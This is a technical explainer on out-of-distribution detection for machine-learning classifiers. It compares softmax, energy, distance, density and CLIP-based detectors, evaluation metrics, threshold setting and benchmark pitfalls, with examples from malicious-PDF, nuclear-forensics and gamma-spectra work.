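The simplest detector takes the largest of the class probabilities the model outputs and treats the input as unfamiliar if that probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The method needs no access to the inside of the model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a hard baseline to beat.

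The probability is a poor measure of confidence, but it can still rank inputs usefully. The digit classifier mentioned earlier gave random noise a top probability of 91 percent, but most digits scored even higher, so the detector still separated the two well. Its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more novel than a random ordinary one, and guessing would score 0.5. Subtler changes were harder to detect. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text gave words from blogs an average top probability of 93 percent, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

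Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. An input with logits of (5, 1, 0) and another with logits of (10, 6, 5) both have a top probability of about 0.976 because the gaps are the same, although the second input matches every class more strongly.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, called the energy:

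E = −log Σ exp(fⱼ)

The energy is about −5.02 for the first input and −10.02 for the second. Lower energy means a more familiar input, so the first input is the more novel of the two. The logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, which is 5 − 5.02 = −0.02 for the first input and 10 − 10.02 = −0.02 for the second. Adding the largest logit therefore cancels the difference in energy between the two inputs.

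Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, assigned a top probability of 1.0 to one of those photographs and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The two images' energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

Energy fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. For example, suppose a model has one input, x, which ranged from −1 to 1 in training, and its two logits are 2x and −2x. At x = 50 the logits are 100 and −100. The top probability is almost exactly 1 and the energy is −100, whereas no training example had an energy below about −2. Both scores would rate this input as more familiar than anything in the training data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, energy also had a slightly lower AUROC than the top probability on two of six collections of unfamiliar images.

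### Distances between internal features

Before it calculates the logits, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called features, often about a thousand of them. A detector can compare these features with those of the training examples.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features normally vary. The software works out the average features μ for each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how features vary together around those averages. The novelty score for an input with features φ(x) is its distance to the nearest class c:

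D(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that is 3 units from the class average on the first feature scores 3²/2² = 2.25. An input that is 3 units away on the second scores 3²/0.5² = 36, because a difference that large is much rarer for that feature.

The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and size. If they don't, the score can be badly wrong. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 5 in another, and the classes are equally common. The shared variance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. An input 4 units from the average of the tighter class should score 16 against that class, but with the shared variance it scores only 16/13, or about 1.2.

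Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that this assumption fails for many modern image networks. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary images, the detector missed 58 percent of unfamiliar images on the more accurate of two networks they compared and 31 percent on the other. An agency therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that a detector will work well on it.

The length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features) caused much of the trouble. In the weaker network, images with short vectors received low novelty scores whether or not they were familiar. Black or single-colour images produce little activity in a network, so their vectors tend to be short. This helps explain why the detector often misses them. A covered camera lens could produce such an image.

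The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before calculating anything, so only its direction counts. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 networks and found it consistently improved detection.

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, also divide each feature vector by its length, which gives a vector z. The novelty score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

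r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

If k is 3 and the three closest training examples are at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.6. With k = 1, the score would be 0.1, and a single stray training example could make a novel input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for 50,000 training images.

Which distance worked better depended on the images being tested. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis detector missed 9 percent of house-number images, compared with 28 percent for the nearest-neighbour detector, but it missed 84 percent of photographs of places, compared with 48 percent. The nearest-neighbour detector improved when Sun and colleagues trained the network to place images of the same class close together, but an existing network would have to be retrained.

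The nearest-neighbour method also requires the agency to keep the features of the training examples for as long as it uses the detector. Modern software can search them in milliseconds, so speed is rarely an obstacle. Storing them may be a problem if the training data are classified, because the features could reveal something about the examples.

Both methods also depend on which differences the network's features preserve. A network learns features that help with its task and may discard everything else. If the gamma-ray detector for shipping containers discarded part of the energy range, a strange peak there would barely change its features, and neither distance would reveal it.

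### SAGE's three geometric measures

Sandia's SAGE project measured novelty in the original inputs instead of a network's features. For a PDF file, these include the number of fonts and scripts. Smith and colleagues proposed three measures of whether to trust a classification:

- **Closeness to training clusters.** Software called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of training examples and gives a new input a strength from 0, for an outlier, to 1, for a full member of a group. A classification deserves more trust if the input is close to a group of the class that the model has chosen.
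- **Position relative to the convex hull.** The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every training example, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. An input outside it forces the model to extrapolate.
- **Closeness to the decision boundary.** The software finds the nearest training example of another class, searches the line between it and the input for the point where the model's answer changes, and then tries random directions for a closer one. Near the boundary, a small change in the input could reverse the answer.

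The team tried the measures on the malicious-PDF classifier described earlier. They compared its training files with files from a university's network traffic and with malicious files that an attack program had altered to evade detection. About half of the altered files got past the classifier.

| Files | Average cluster strength | Average distance outside the hull | Average distance from the boundary |
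|---|---|---|---|
| Training files | 0.742 | 0 | 0.019 |
| University traffic | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Altered malicious files | 0 | 0.084 | 0.017 |

Every altered file was an outlier and lay outside the hull. But the university's files also had an average cluster strength close to zero, so a warning based on that measure would flag much of the ordinary traffic too. The hull separated the two sets better. However, its perfect result on the training files doesn't show that its false alarm rate is low, because a hull drawn around those files must contain all of them.

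Distance from the boundary measures ambiguity more than novelty. In a synthetic test, the two classes lay on parallel planes one unit apart. Points beyond one of the planes, where there were no training data, were about twice as far from the boundary as points on the plane, so the unfamiliar points looked more trustworthy by this measure.

### Why the hull fails with many features

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it reaches further than every training example in at least one direction. A new point is unlikely to do this when there are only two features, but each extra feature adds directions, and the point needs to be extreme in only one of them.

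The effect is easy to calculate for points spread evenly through a ball. Imagine a smaller ball around each training point, with the line from the centre to that point as its diameter. The hull always fits inside these smaller balls taken together. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, so with d features it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume. The hull of n training points therefore fills at most

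n / 2ᵈ

of the large ball. With 30 features, the hull of a million points fills less than 0.1 percent. At least 99.9 percent of new points from exactly the same distribution would be outside it, and a detector that used the hull would raise a warning for almost all of them. Features in real data are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions, but the PDF classifier has 135 inputs.

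Calculating a hull in that many dimensions is also impractical. Smith and colleagues instead took three features at a time, drew a hull for each set, and reported the greatest distance by which the input fell outside any of them. A point outside one of these hulls must be outside the full hull, but some points outside the full hull fall inside all the smaller ones, so this method misses them.

They reported that the shortcut was 95 percent accurate with 20 features and nearly 100 percent accurate with 60 or more. The training points filled a sphere, and the test points came from the cube around it. With 20 features, the sphere takes up less than 3 parts in 100 million of the cube's volume. If the test points were spread evenly, almost all of them were outside the sphere, and a detector that labeled every point "outside" would have done at least as well.

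In another, more informative test, the training data formed two rings, one inside the other, and the test points lay on a larger ring outside both. With three features, the shortcut correctly placed all the test points about 0.5 units outside the hull. With eight features, the scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.69, where a negative score means inside the hull. The hull also cannot detect gaps in the data. Points in the empty space within the inner ring counted as deep inside the hull.

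Clustering also had problems with eight features. When the two rings contained 2,000 training points, HDBSCAN treated almost all new points from the same rings as outliers. It did much better with about 85,600 points, but when the team added 20 points far from both rings, it merged the rings into a single cluster. It then gave nearly every test point a membership strength close to 1, including the points outside both rings. A few unusual records in a real dataset could likewise prevent the method from flagging out-of-distribution inputs.

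### Density: how common similar inputs were

A density score estimates how thickly the training data cover the region around an input. The kernel density estimate puts a small bell curve around each training example and averages their heights at the new input:

p(x) ∝ (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. Suppose the training examples have values of 1, 2 and 3. With h = 1, the density at 2 is about 190 times the density at 6, but with h = 3 it is only 2.3 times the density at 6. A bandwidth that is too large makes strange inputs look ordinary, and one that is too small has the opposite effect.

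This method also works poorly when inputs have many features. An ordinary input differs slightly from each training example on every feature, and the differences add up until it is far from all of them. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) applied kernel density estimates to a network's features instead of the raw input. Their method needs no class labels, so it can also work with models that predict quantities. In materials science, *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a kernel density score reliably identified arrangements of atoms that required a model to extrapolate, without the need to train several models and compare their answers.

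When police seize smuggled uranium, nuclear forensics investigators want to know how it was made, because this can help trace its source. The production process affects the surface of uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, and neural networks can learn to recognise the process from electron microscope images. However, such a network will also assign one of the processes it was trained on to a sample made in a new way.

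At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Ly, Nizinski and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Non-parametric Density Estimation For Models Predicting Processing History*, added a density score to warn of such samples. Their published code, *OOD Detection*, identifies the method as a weighted nearest-neighbour density estimate. The standard unweighted version is

p(x) ∝ k / (n × r_kᵈ)

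The smallest ball around the input that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour contains k of the n training examples. Its volume grows with r_kᵈ, where r_k is the distance to that neighbour and d is the number of features. With two features, doubling the distance reduces the estimated density to a quarter.

The team tested the detector on eight sets of unfamiliar data and reported an average AUROC of at least 0.91. An average can hide a weak result on one set, and an investigator would care most about the sets that resemble a real seizure. The score also does not show why an image is unfamiliar. *Improving Robustness for Model Discerning Synthesis Process of Uranium Oxide* (2023) reports that the low-level properties of microscope images commonly differ between training and use. A warning could therefore come from an unknown production process or a different microscope, and the investigator would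 have to find out which.

Known physics can make a density or distance score more suitable for an instrument. In *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra*, Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues estimate the mix of radioactive isotopes in a gamma-ray recording and look for unfamiliar recordings. They treat each spectrum as a probability distribution over energies. Doubling the recording time roughly doubles every count but leaves this distribution almost unchanged, so a longer recording should not look unfamiliar.

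### Why a strange image can have a high density

Deep generative models can fail badly at density scoring, even though they seem well suited to it because many of them learn to estimate the probability of a whole image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from.

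The most probable single outcome may be nothing like a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is far less probable than the sequence of all heads, but there are vastly more of them. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads as normal.

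Images behave similarly. The house numbers' pixel values had an average close to that of the photographs but varied less, so the house numbers lay near the centre of the distribution, where density is high and real photographs are rare. Some later detectors therefore flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones.

Others estimate density from a network's features instead of pixels. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, train a small additional model called a normalizing flow, which transforms the features z into a simple bell-shaped distribution through a reversible function g:

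log p(z) = log p₀(g(z)) + log |det ∂g/∂z|

The first term is the density of the transformed features in the bell-shaped distribution. The second corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around z. The method works with a trained network and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot recover differences that the network's features don't preserve.

### Training with example outliers

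The detectors described so far can work without examples of unfamiliar inputs. If developers have some, they can train a model to respond differently to them. One method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the energy, adding this penalty to the usual training loss:

λ × [average of max(0, E_in − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E_out)²]

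The penalty pushes the energy of ordinary images below m_in and that of outliers above m_out. If m_in is −20 and m_out is −6, an ordinary image with an energy of −18 adds 2² = 4 to the first average, and an outlier with an energy of −9 adds 3² = 9 to the second. Images already on the correct side of their threshold add nothing.

With a large, varied collection of web images as the outliers, this training reduced the share of unfamiliar images the detector missed from 33 percent to 3 percent. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets, but they were ordinary pictures of scenes, textures and numbers, and the web collection probably contained many similar ones.

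An agency facing an adversary may have no comparable collection of outliers to train on. When Smith and colleagues tried outlier exposure on the altered malicious PDFs, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the simple top-probability score. DeepMCDD, which trains a network to gather each class into a compact sphere and measures an input's distance from the centre, reached 0.96. The team called these results preliminary and had adapted the outlier exposure method from software for images. Still, the results show that training with the wrong outliers may not help. Retraining also changes the model, so the agency would have to repeat any tests it had done on the original.

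### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Many recent out-of-distribution detectors for images use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. It converts both images and text into features that software can compare directly. A user can list the classes in words and measure how well an image matches each one, without training a new classifier.

Comparing only the task's own class names would repeat the weakness of softmax, since a picture of a truck has to match either "cat" or "dog" better. Many detectors therefore add negative labels, which are words for things outside the task. If sᵢ is the image's similarity to label i, a common familiarity score is

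S = Σ over task labels of exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ over all labels of exp(sⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "cat", 0.20 to "dog" and 0.28 to "truck". With only the first two labels, "cat" gets 99.3 percent of the total. With "truck" added as a negative label, the two task labels together get only 4.8 percent, so the detector can reject the picture. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 negative labels, the same list as several earlier methods.

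The warning means that the truck picture is outside the list of classes, not that it is unfamiliar to CLIP, whose training data probably included many trucks. A blurred or badly lit cat may match "cat" best and raise no warning, even if the agency's classifier has never been trained on such images. The method also needs classes that people can name and that appear often in captioned pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to work on gamma-ray spectra, PDF metadata or subtle differences in the surface of yellowcake.

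Other detectors use pretrained models but need no class names. *Forte* (2024) combines features from CLIP and two models trained on images alone, then applies a kernel density estimate or a similar method to find images atypical of the reference data. It needs no class labels or example outliers. An agency could use this approach when it has plenty of ordinary images but no reliable list of what they show.

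### Which detectors lead in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the recent comparisons use everyday photographs. Most often, ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the familiar data, and pictures of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures are the unfamiliar data. On this task, *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that CLIP with both task labels and outside labels beat a range of detectors that used only images. The best CLIP version had an average AUROC of 0.926.

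The comparison doesn't show that language caused the difference, because the image-only detectors used networks trained on ImageNet, while CLIP had learned from a far larger collection. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) provides a closer comparison by including DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without captions. A simple CLIP detector had an AUROC of 0.908, and a simple output score on DINOv2 had 0.847. But CLIP classified only 67 percent of the familiar images correctly, compared with 86 percent for DINOv2. An agency that replaced its classifier with CLIP to get better warnings might therefore get many more wrong answers on ordinary inputs. It could avoid this by keeping its existing classifier and using CLIP only as a detector.

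For a classifier already in use, distance scores are among the strongest choices. Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis distance outperformed other recent detectors that need no retraining, across networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in a single score. Combining them is reasonable because each distance missed many images that the other caught in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests.

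These papers use different networks and different unfamiliar images, so their results can't be merged into one ranking. The results are also a poor guide to government data that look nothing like photographs, such as microscope images, spectra or file metadata. For such data, an agency would do better to start with a nearest-neighbour or density score on its own model's features and compare it with the top probability, which takes almost no computation.

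## Thresholds, error rates and the limits of detection

Someone must choose the threshold at which a novelty score triggers a warning. A low threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. Published results usually reduce this trade-off to one or two numbers, which can make a detector look far more useful than it would be where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

### What AUROC measures

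AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one ordinary and one unfamiliar input, in which the unfamiliar input has the higher novelty score. Suppose four ordinary inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unfamiliar ones have scores of 4, 5 and 7. The unfamiliar input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. This equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged as the threshold falls.

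The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance across every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90 percent of unfamiliar inputs higher than any ordinary input, and scores the remaining 10 percent just like ordinary inputs. The second gives every unfamiliar input a score typical of the top 10 percent of ordinary inputs. If an agency can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs, the first detector catches 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones and the second catches 1 percent.

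Many papers report the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, or FPR@95, but they differ in which class they count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when it accepts 95 percent of the ordinary ones.

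FPR@95 depends on whether unfamiliar or ordinary inputs are treated as the positive class, but AUROC does not. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, an FPR@95 of 65 percent means that the detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 65 percent of ordinary inputs. If ordinary inputs are positive, the same value means that it flags only 5 percent of ordinary inputs but misses 65 percent of unfamiliar ones. An agency can set the threshold in advance under the second convention, because that requires only ordinary data. Under the first, it would need a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet.

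### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs. It raises 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are correct. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each warning, finding those 95 unfamiliar inputs will take more than 400 hours.

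In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share t of those and flags a share f of ordinary inputs, then

share of warnings that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

For half of the warnings in this example to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs while still catching 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC does not show whether it can do this, as the two detectors with a score of 0.95 illustrate.

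The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their inputs are unfamiliar. One test in OpenOOD v1.5 contains 49,000 unfamiliar images and 45,000 ordinary ones. At the same error rates as before, about 95 percent of its warnings would be correct.

### Setting a threshold from ordinary data

To choose a threshold, developers set aside ordinary inputs that they did not use to train the model or fit the detector. Training examples are unsuitable because a detector fitted to them tends to score them as more familiar than other ordinary inputs. For example, if the detector measures the distance to the nearest training example, each training example gets a distance of zero because its nearest neighbour is itself.

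If the detector gives n held-out inputs the scores s₁ to sₙ, a new input with score s has the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If 30 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new input, p is 31/1,000, or 0.031. An agency that accepts false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary inputs would raise a warning, because p is below 0.05.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000, so the chance that it is among the highest 50 is 5 percent. This holds for any detector and any distribution of data.

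The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over the samples of ordinary inputs that developers might have held out, so the threshold from any one sample may be too loose or too strict. With 99 held-out inputs, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 1.7 and 10 percent. With 999, the range narrows to about 3.7 to 6.4 percent. The number of held-out inputs also limits how strict a threshold can be. With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999. Setting that threshold precisely requires many more.

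The guarantee also no longer holds when ordinary inputs change. For example, if the threshold had been set on SAGE's training files, far more than 5 percent of the university traffic would probably have set off false alarms. An agency therefore has to set the threshold on recent data from the place where it will use the detector, and reset it as the data change.

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee any particular detection rate. If a detector gave every input a random score, conformal p-values would still limit its false alarms to 5 percent, but it would catch only 5 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. To learn how many a detector will catch, the agency has to test it on unfamiliar inputs, and the result applies only to inputs like those.

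### Results for near and far images

Researchers commonly divide unfamiliar inputs into "near" ones, which resemble the training classes, and "far" ones, which do not. For a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, other small photographs of objects are near and handwritten digits are far. A vision-language detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.918 on the photographs and 1.000 on the digits.

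ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other images are near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how difficult they were to detect, so "near" in their ImageNet results partly means "difficult for the detectors of 2023".

The table gives average AUROCs on this benchmark. The averages for Swin-T, a small image transformer, use figures from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Those for EVA-02, a much stronger image model, use the best results that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for each dataset.

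| Detector | Image model | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Top probability | Swin-T | 0.768 | 0.863 |
| ASH | Swin-T | 0.465 | 0.446 |
| Best of 21 for each dataset | EVA-02 | 0.947 | 0.976 |

ASH removes weak signals inside the network before calculating a score. It was the best of these detectors on ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, but did worse than chance on Swin-T. An agency that chose ASH from the 2023 ranking and then changed its image model could have had a detector that rated ordinary images as more novel than strange ones.

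Detection performance also depends on how a network is trained, even when its architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best in every case. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76 percent, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy, calibration and OOD detection were largely independent of one another across more than 500 models and three real-world tasks.

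The EVA-02 results show that strong models have improved considerably, but an average AUROC doesn't show the large differences in how many images are missed. The table below uses a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary images.

| Unfamiliar images | Group in OpenOOD | AUROC | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
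| NINCO | Near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 0.842 | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, whereas an agency has to choose beforehand. But they also understate how well detectors perform, because several of the older datasets contain objects that belong to ImageNet's classes, and the test penalises a detector for correctly accepting them. This may be part of the reason why Textures, which is supposed to be far from ImageNet, was harder than NINCO, whose makers had checked every image.

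The hardest set in the table, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 images that were mislabelled in ImageNet's validation set. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because the images come from the same source as the ordinary ones, a detector cannot use differences in camera or style to identify them. Every combination of the study's eight classifiers and 21 detectors missed at least 64 percent of them.

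Vision-language models with a list of negative labels did somewhat better. When another AI model wrote a list of look-alikes for each ImageNet class, the best vision-language model missed 51 percent of the images of unfamiliar objects. With the correct names of those objects, the same vision-language model missed only 6 percent. It could evidently tell these images apart, but the low miss rate depended on having the names in advance, which an agency usually doesn't.

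Detection can be harder still on scientific data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict properties of materials, and on average they scored little better than chance. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials, to see whether the models' internal features could separate them. On three of the five tasks it scored between 0.49 and 0.50, so it found no usable difference in those features. On the other two it scored about 0.60, nearly 0.08 above the average detector. A better detector might help with those two tasks, but the first three probably need a model with different features.

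### Tests that mislead

An agency without a suitable benchmark can make its own. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests leaving one or more classes out of the training data and using them as the unfamiliar inputs. The developers of the yellowcake classifier described earlier could leave out one production process and see whether the detector flags samples made with it.

If a model has already learned from a class of inputs, evaluators have to retrain it without that class before they can test whether a detector flags the class as unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the unfamiliar class, although the model and the detector had both learned from memos. The detector correctly treated them as familiar and scored an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training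 data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

Scores can also be too high. Some detectors have settings that developers tune on examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that such a detector may learn to recognise one particular dataset. If developers tune it on half of that dataset and test it on the other half, it will score very well, but the result will not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. A sounder test uses a kind that was not used in tuning. In the yellowcake example, developers could tune the detector on samples from one omitted process and test it on samples from another.

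### SAGE's comparison on evasive PDF files

The SAGE project compared three detectors, using 16,777 of the altered malicious PDF files as unfamiliar inputs and 10,000 files from the training collection as ordinary ones. DeepMCDD did far better than the top probability and outlier exposure. This comparison seems to provide the kind of evidence a cyber defence team needs.

The table that gives the AUROCs also contains error counts, and these cast doubt on the scores. According to the caption, evasive files are the positives and the threshold catches 95 percent of them. At that threshold, the table has DeepMCDD wrongly flagging 9,972 of the 10,000 ordinary files. A detector that does this cannot have the AUROC of 96.28 percent in the table. The ROC curve never falls as the threshold is lowered, so it can be no higher than 0.949 until 99.72 percent of ordinary files have been flagged, and no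 higher than 1 after that. The largest possible area is

0.9972 × 0.949 + 0.0028 × 1 = 0.949

The table does not consistently swap the ordinary files that a detector flagged with those that it passed, although that is the obvious explanation. The same kind of calculation shows that swapping them back in every row creates new contradictions.

| Detector | AUROC in the table | Possible range with the counts as printed | Possible range with the two columns swapped |
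|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 79.05 | 12.1 to 95.6 | 82.9 to 99.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 58.99 | 26.7 to 96.4 | 68.3 to 98.6 |
| DeepMCDD | 96.28 | 0.3 to 94.9 | 94.6 to 100.0 |

The AUROCs would fit if DeepMCDD's counts alone were in the opposite order. This is plausible because Smith and colleagues took the DeepMCDD software from a different source than the software for the other two methods, and the programs may define the positive class differently. If the order is reversed, DeepMCDD flagged only 28 ordinary files, while the top probability flagged 87 percent of all ordinary files and outlier exposure flagged 72 percent.

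This remains a guess, and the ranking does not hold in another column of the table. That column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure based on the share of warnings that are right. Outlier exposure scores best there, at 91.01, and DeepMCDD scores worst, at 58.29. A team should not choose a detector from this table unless someone reruns the comparison. The new test should also use ordinary files from current network traffic.

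### Why no detector catches every kind of novelty

Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar readings follow the same curve shifted to an average of 2. A detector that treats higher readings as more novel has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that scores readings by their distance from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of only 0.86, even though it uses the correct density of the ordinary readings.

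If the unfamiliar readings average −2 instead, the first detector's AUROC falls to 0.08, while the second's is still 0.86. The right choice of detector therefore depends on what the unfamiliar readings will look like, which cannot be learned from the ordinary data because they are identical in both cases.

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* If unfamiliar inputs can follow any pattern, no method that learns only from ordinary data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector. This rules out a general-purpose detector with a guaranteed detection rate. The paper also identified restricted conditions in which detection can be learned, so the theorems do not rule out a useful detector for a limited set of unfamiliar inputs.

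Any detector that accepts 95 percent of ordinary inputs must also accept a large region of possible inputs, and an attacker can try to place a malicious file inside that region. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which attacks easily defeated existing detectors. The evasive PDF files in the SAGE tests are weak evidence to the contrary, because the program that generated them was designed to fool the classifier, not to keep the novelty score low.

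### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors are not designed to measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the model's internal features are unusual, and output scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. Either score can be wrong about whether the input comes from a different distribution.

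Their simplest example is a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it produced almost the same features for both, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A detector may also fail to pick out the right features even when the network has learned them. Li and colleagues improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by using only the features most relevant to the unfamiliar images being tested. But features chosen for one set of images made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar images.

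A detector based on output scores can flag an ordinary input as unfamiliar because it is ambiguous. A photograph that contains both a desk and a computer could reasonably have either label, so the model gives neither a high score, even though the photograph resembles the training data. In one comparison of such images with unfamiliar ones, output scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurs when the model gives a known label a high score for something new. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, output scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 image models.

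Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies leave the mismatch in place:

- Training several models and measuring their disagreement shows how uncertain they are about the boundaries between known classes. With more training data this uncertainty shrinks, but unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.
- Adding an "anything else" class works only for novelties similar to the examples in it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
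- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes in their tests. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of the known classes, which a good model should still recognise.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that detection improved steadily with the size of the pretrained model. Li and colleagues had already acknowledged that larger models help, but thought progress on images similar to the training data was too slow to solve the problem. The Fi-ImageNet-1k results support their view, since a model with 6.7 billion parameters still missed 64 percent of the images.

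They also call part of the error irreducible, because a linear classifier trained on the network's final features for both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two. That claim is too strong, because a more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might have done better.

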